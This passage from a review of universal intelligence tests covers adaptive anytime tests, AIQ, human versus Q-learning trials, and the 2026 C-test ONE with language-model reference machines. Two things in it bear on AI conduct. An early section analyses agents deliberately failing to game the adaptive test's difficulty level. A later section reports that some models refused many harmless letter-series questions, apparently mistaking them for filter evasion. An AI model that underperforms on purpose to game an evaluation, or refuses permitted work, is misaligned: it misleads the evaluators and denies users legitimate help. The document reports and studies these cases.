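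The tiny first slot lets the test suit very fast programs. It adds little time for slower agents, because the slot passes one second after 35 environments, which together last about 3 seconds. But it lowers their scores much more. A one-hour test completes 52 environments, and an agent that cannot act in under a second gets zero in the first 35, so even perfect play in the other 17 gives only 17/52, or about 0.33. Running the test for a day adds only eight environments, because the slots have become so long. The paper allows the tester to change the starting values if something is known about the agent, but scores are then comparable only between agents tested with the same starting values.

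The algorithm also has to deal with agents that fail on purpose. If any failure, however small, sent an agent back to its previous level, the agent could alternate between rewards of 0.99 and −0.01 and average 0.49 without ever meeting a hard environment. Under the actual rule, a reward of 0.99 multiplies ξ by 1.495, and it takes a reward of about −0.66 to return ξ to its earlier value, so an agent that alternates between the two averages only about 0.16. It also can't stay at the same level forever, because environments are never repeated and the easy ones run out.

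### Whether the mean reward shows the level reached

An honest agent at the limit of its ability may earn less than this cheat. The test makes the environments more complex when the agent earns more than zero and simpler when it earns less, so its rewards settle near zero whether its limit is level 10 or level 100.

Suppose two fast programs earn 0.2 in every environment until they reach their limits, and zero from then on. Each success raises ξ by 10%. The first program's limit is level 10, which it passes after 25 environments with a total reward of 5. The second's is level 100, which it passes after 49 with a total of 9.8. After 60 environments, which take about 20 hours, they score 0.083 and 0.163. After 80, which would take almost eight years, they score 0.063 and 0.123. The better program stays ahead, but both scores fall towards zero as the test goes on. If agents do have such limits,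 a tester can compare only scores from tests of the same length, and should report ξ as well. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe treated the record of ξ as extra information, not as a second measure of intelligence.

In their view, agents do not have such limits, because complex environments contain simple patterns. For example, an environment may behave like one simple environment if the agent's first action is "left" and like another if it is "right". Its complexity is roughly the sum of the two, yet the agent meets only one of them. Or the agent may reach the complex part only by making one particular sequence of ten left-or-right choices, which a random agent makes on average once in 1,024 attempts. An agent slightly better than random should therefore keep earning slightly more than zero however complex the environments become, and its mean reward should settle at a positive value.

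For this to work, simple patterns must turn up inside large environments about as often as simple environments turn up on their own. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought this was true for K but did not confirm it for Ktmax, which their test uses. They wrote in the slides that convergence "should be shown theoretically or experimentally".

The argument also weakens the case for adapting the test to an agent's ability. If agents can score well by exploiting simple patterns at every level, raising ξ does not lead to environments that match their ability, and if they can't, their scores fall towards zero.

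### Later revisions

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) reinterprets the test's result as a reflection of how far an agent can get in complexity and speed, not an average over all environments. That would be a sensible score, but the 2010 algorithm returns a mean reward. The paper also points out that the test adapts only the time an agent has to act, not how long it sees the information. Viewing time can matter a great deal. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, can note the positions of nine numerals in 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to note even one. The paper outlines a more general procedure that chooses each task, time slot and form of presentation based on all earlier results, but it gives no fixed rule for choosing.

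*Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera's 2011 master's thesis from the same project, made two practical complaints about the test. It argued that able agents spend too long on easy exercises. It also described two agents that both scored 0.47, though one had stable results and the other's were still fluctuating when the test stopped. Insa Cabrera proposed reporting the variance of the results as well as the score.

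*C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) made a more fundamental revision, dropping both the adaptive procedure and the use of an environment's complexity to measure difficulty. It defined a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that achieves an acceptable result, so a complex environment with a simple solution counts as easy. An agent whose program is 80 bits long cannot do acceptably well in any task with a difficulty above 80, because its program would be a shorter solution. Its success rate, plotted against difficulty, must therefore be zero beyond 80. The area under this curve is finite and can serve as the score, which gives an agent credit for coping with harder tasks.

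The drawback is that a tester has to find the shortest acceptable policy for every task, and Hernández-Orallo considered a search among policies of 200 bits extremely challenging. Infinitely many tasks can also have the same difficulty. To choose among them, he went back to weights of 2^−K, which depend on the reference machine.

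## Running the test and reading the scores

In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness built AIQ, a program that estimates Υ by sampling environments. The same year, the anYnt project gave a simplified version of its anytime test to people and to a learning algorithm.

### AIQ: sampling programs at random

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) found a way to avoid calculating K. Their software generates random bits until they form a complete program, then runs it as an environment. Each extra bit halves the chance of getting a particular program, so short programs turn up more often, much as the formula requires. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled programs.

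This saves a lot of computing. To find the complexity of one 15-symbol program, the C-test of 1998 had to run over two trillion programs. The drawback is that an AIQ tester learns only the length of one program that produces an environment, not how complex the environment is.

The reference machine is BF, a programming language whose eight symbols are instructions to move along a tape, change the number in a cell, read, write and loop. In each cycle the program can read the agent's past actions, and it outputs a reward and then an observation. For example, the two-symbol program ",." copies an action to the reward, so the agent only has to find out which action gives the highest reward. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random value, so that environments can involve chance. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a cycle; about 90% stayed within this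 limit. Each program starts with the sign-reversing bit that Alexander and Hutter later adopted, so a random agent has an expected score of zero.

They tested six kinds of agent, using 10,000 samples for each except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as follows.

| Rank | Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as an approximation of AIXI |
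| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Like Q(0), but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| 4 | Q(0) | Q-learning: estimates the long-term reward of each action after each observation |
| 5 | Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations |
| 6 | Random | Acts at random |

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter runs every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because it learns its complex model slowly. The other agents kept their order. An AIQ score therefore means little without the length of the run. A second experiment varied MC-AIXI's settings in runs of 50,000 cycles. The more futures it simulated, the higher it scored, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point. This is better evidence for the test than the ranking is, because it is harder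 to dispute that the same agent is more capable when it plans further ahead.

In a sample of 200,000 usable BF programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found programs of under five symbols uninteresting and many 30-symbol programs incomprehensible. Their software ran fewer of the short programs to reduce random error, and corrected the average to compensate.

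Legg and Veness also altered the reference machine by changing the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarging the observations, swapping the order of observation and reward, and raising the step limit. None of this changed the overall pattern of results. But all these machines were versions of BF, and they admitted that they had only one data point on whether a simple, natural machine gives sensible results.

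Vadinský repeated the experiment in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). His scores matched the originals well for Freq and the three Q-learning agents but not for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of actions also affected the results. He considered the test reliable on the whole, but noted that the differences between agents were small, so the test's environments may be too simple. In a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he still judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test.

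In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) added two deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks. With enough training, these agents reached about the same maximum AIQ as classical Q-learning, although scores differed widely after short training. Deep learning can handle far richer environments than Q-learning's table can, so the similar maximum scores suggest that BF programs of this size do not require that ability.

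AIQ is one answer to Hutter's Problem 7b, to develop a practical version of the measure that works with limited computing, and a start on Problem 7c, to run experiments with it. It ranks algorithms, as Hutter's more modest proposal required, but Legg and Veness compared the ranking with their own expectations rather than with an established measure.

### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same test to Q-learning and 20 people. The people were PhD students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each did seven exercises, in spaces of 3 to 9 cells, with 20 steps in the smallest space and 80 in the largest. At an estimated 4 seconds per action, all 350 steps take a little over 20 minutes.

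The player moves between connected cells that also contain Good and Evil, the two objects from the anytime project's balanced environments. Both repeat a fixed sequence of moves. The player has to work out which is which and where Good will go next. The researchers used neutral symbols, rather than, say, a skull for Evil, to avoid giving people an advantage. They also simplified the anytime test considerably. Speed did not count, the difficulty did not adapt to the player, and the sequences of moves came from a simple random procedure instead of a universal language.

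People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, on a scale where random play would average zero. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning. A large human advantage in these environments is therefore unlikely, but the study cannot show that people and Q-learning perform equally well.

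One explanation is that Q-learning had an unfair advantage. The researchers tried 400 combinations of its two main settings, each in 1,000 sessions with environments of this kind, and kept the best. The people had no such preparation. They also could not forget one exercise before starting the next, as Q-learning could. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that this may be why an exercise's complexity predicted people's rewards less well (a correlation of −0.26, against −0.44 for Q-learning). They measured complexity by compressing the sequence of moves with a standard file-compression method.

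Legg and Veness suspected that the environments caused the result, because algorithms are better suited than people to simple random patterns. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. This is the more likely explanation, because the exercises cover only repeating movements on at most nine cells. But their judgement of Q-learning comes from outside the test, and someone could argue that the result should change it. More steps might not favour people either, because Q-learning needs many interactions to reach its best performance.

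### Letter series and IQ

Hutter had suggested comparing people's results with their IQ scores, which had already been done with the C-test in 1998. Its questions are letter series such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado generated the series with short programs on a very small machine and graded their difficulty by Kt.

They rejected any series with two equally simple continuations. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c if the n-th letter appears n times, or with d if every letter after a appears twice. Without this check, a test-taker could lose marks for finding a valid rule.

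The questions had complexities from 7 to 14, according to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012). Questions below 7 looked trivial, and those above 14 were very hard. People's scores correlated strongly with their results on some IQ tests, though Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede that the experimental procedure was amateur. This correlation is some evidence on Problem 7a, the relation to IQ tests, but only for sequence prediction.

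The correlation did not carry over to machines. In 2003 an undergraduate project produced a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests, mostly by checking for standard patterns, such as arithmetic progressions and Fibonacci numbers, and looking up words in a list. It could also score slightly better than people on the C-test. A short test of letter series is informative about people because skill at them tends to go with other mental abilities, which this program lacked. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that current models' training data may resemble the questions, so a higher score may reflect more data rather than more intelligence.

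### The C-test of 2026

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo published a successor, C-test ONE, which generates new questions and uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is now a prompt in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of a series is a form of Kt, with prompts as programs and tokens as steps:

difficulty = bits needed to encode the prompt + log₂(tokens used)

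Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The model gives each possible prompt a probability, and likelier prompts take fewer bits. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 1,024, for example, takes 10 bits. The probability is calculated given the terms already shown, so the prompt only has to supply what they leave out. The token count includes the model's reasoning. If the fewest bits a successful prompt can take is 40, and the model uses 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 40 + log₂(1,024) = 40 + 10 = 50 bits.

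To make a question, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a medium-sized model, writes a rule and produces the series, which must be the same on repeated runs. It then looks for shorter versions of the rule, and for rival rules that fit the terms shown but continue differently. The software shows more terms until every rival is clearly more complex than the intended rule. Finally, a small reference model, usually Qwen3-14B, tries to continue the series with the help of various prompts. If one works, the question is certified, even if the model could not have answered it unaided, and the simplest successful prompt sets its difficulty.

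One series alternates among Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The 13 terms shown include sweet, sour, salty and bitter, and the next term is umami. Qwen3-14B was tested with four prompts.

| Prompt | Bits | Tokens | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 5,820 | Failed | – |
| basic tastes | 30.8 | 3,723 | Failed | – |
| 5 basic tastes | 31.6 | 1,184 | Correct | 41.8 |
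| The 5 basic tastes | 39.5 | 3,136 | Correct | 51.1 |

The difficulty is therefore 41.8 bits. This is an upper limit, because an untried prompt might need fewer bits. Without the number 5, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" after four tastes, and several of the models that later took the test made the same mistake.

Of 151 questions, 51 passed every stage with Qwen3-14B. Twelve language models tried each one three times and had to give the next five terms correctly. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so the models failed more often on harder questions. Three of the 51 turned out to have a simpler reading that the checks had missed.

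Cruder measures also predict success. The number of characters in the original rule gives a correlation of −0.68, and the new measure without running time gives −0.78. Running time hardly matters here because it adds less than 14 bits under the 12,000-token limit. The experiment supports grading questions by the information needed to solve them, but it provides little evidence on Hutter's question of which resource-bounded complexity is best.

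Each model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For those ten, the two rankings had a correlation of +0.76. This comes close to the modest experiment in Problem 7c, a test of sequence prediction that ranks algorithms much as standard measures do.

Hernández-Orallo also reports that the questions extend about 190 bits beyond the level of the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's fitted success rate falls to one third at 190 bits, and the hardest question is at 380. But only ten questions are in that range, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them in most of its attempts. With so few questions, its true success rate there could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

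Refusals make some scores harder to interpret. Anthropic's models refused many questions, possibly because cryptic series looked like attempts to get round their safety filters. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model. He estimates that other models gave about two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1, so that score does not measure a single agent.

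### Whether language models settle the choice of machine

The choice of reference machine is arbitrary, and Hernández-Orallo presents language models as a solution because they set human culture as the standard. He repeated the certification with two other small models.

| Reference model | Certified questions | Correlation with success | Hardest question (bits) | GPT-5.6 Sol falls to one third at (bits) |
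|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 380 | 190 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 187 | 178 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 190 | 283 |

The twelve models ranked in nearly the same order under all three reference models, with correlations of 0.92 or more. That is encouraging, but two of the reference models belong to the same family, and all three learned from human text. The twelve also range from very small models to leading commercial ones, so most reasonable tests would separate them. The range beyond GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the reference model. It almost disappears with Phi-4-reasoning and does not exist with Qwen3-8B.

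Hernández-Orallo also checked whether the test favours its reference models. On 28 questions that Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning had both certified, each model's own difficulty values predicted its answers better than the other's did, though the effect was small for Phi-4-reasoning. He therefore excludes reference models from the ranking. For the twelve test-takers, the two sets of values worked about equally well.

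This is a reasonable choice of machine for anyone interested in problems that people find meaningful, but it does not solve Problem 4h, the search for a natural machine. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the questions are in English and draw mainly on Western culture, and a different language or culture would change their complexity. The proofs that scores depend on the machine also still apply, since a developer could train a reference model to assign low complexity to particular prompts. A tester should at least publish the exact reference model and use one unrelated to the models under test.

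C-test ONE also leaves out much of what Υ is meant to measure. The series do not change in response to the answers, so the test-taker never has to explore, plan or give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Legg and Veness had made this objection to the original C-test. Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as a next step, with difficulty based on the shortest good solution, as in *C-tests revisited*.

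### ARC, SuperARC and generality

The best-known test with roots in the same theory is ARC, which François Chollet created in 2019. The test-taker works out a hidden rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. According to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC is a benchmark for all the major AI models, and its third version, ARC-AGI-3, has AI agents play video games. This version is closer to Legg and Hutter's setting than any letter-series test, because the agent's actions affect what happens next.

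However, the theory does not determine ARC's questions or scores. In Hernández-Orallo's account, people designed most of the puzzles by hand and human performance sets their difficulty, so each version needs replacing once AI systems master it. SuperARC, another 2026 test, does use algorithmic complexity, but he criticises it for using a fixed set of mostly binary sequences without checking for rival continuations. He is describing competitors to his own test, but the contrast with SuperARC is still useful to a tester. SuperARC is designed to remove cultural knowledge as contamination, while C-test ONE uses that knowledge as the standard.

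Elsewhere, researchers often start from the definition and then replace it. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, adopts Υ, calls it practically uncomputable, and substitutes a weighted sum of scores on a finite list of tasks. This sum is easy to calculate, but it depends on the choice of tasks and weights, much as Υ depends on the choice of reference machine.

A weighted sum, including Υ itself, also cannot show how general an agent is. Suppose a test has ten equally weighted tasks. A specialist that gets full marks on five and nothing on the rest scores 0.5, and so does an agent that gets half marks on all ten. A tester who cares about generality has to report the separate results as well as the total. Success curves like those of C-test ONE supply part of this information. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls from two thirds at 129 bits to one third at 190,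 so over a wide range of difficulty the model solves some questions and fails others that the test rates as equally hard.
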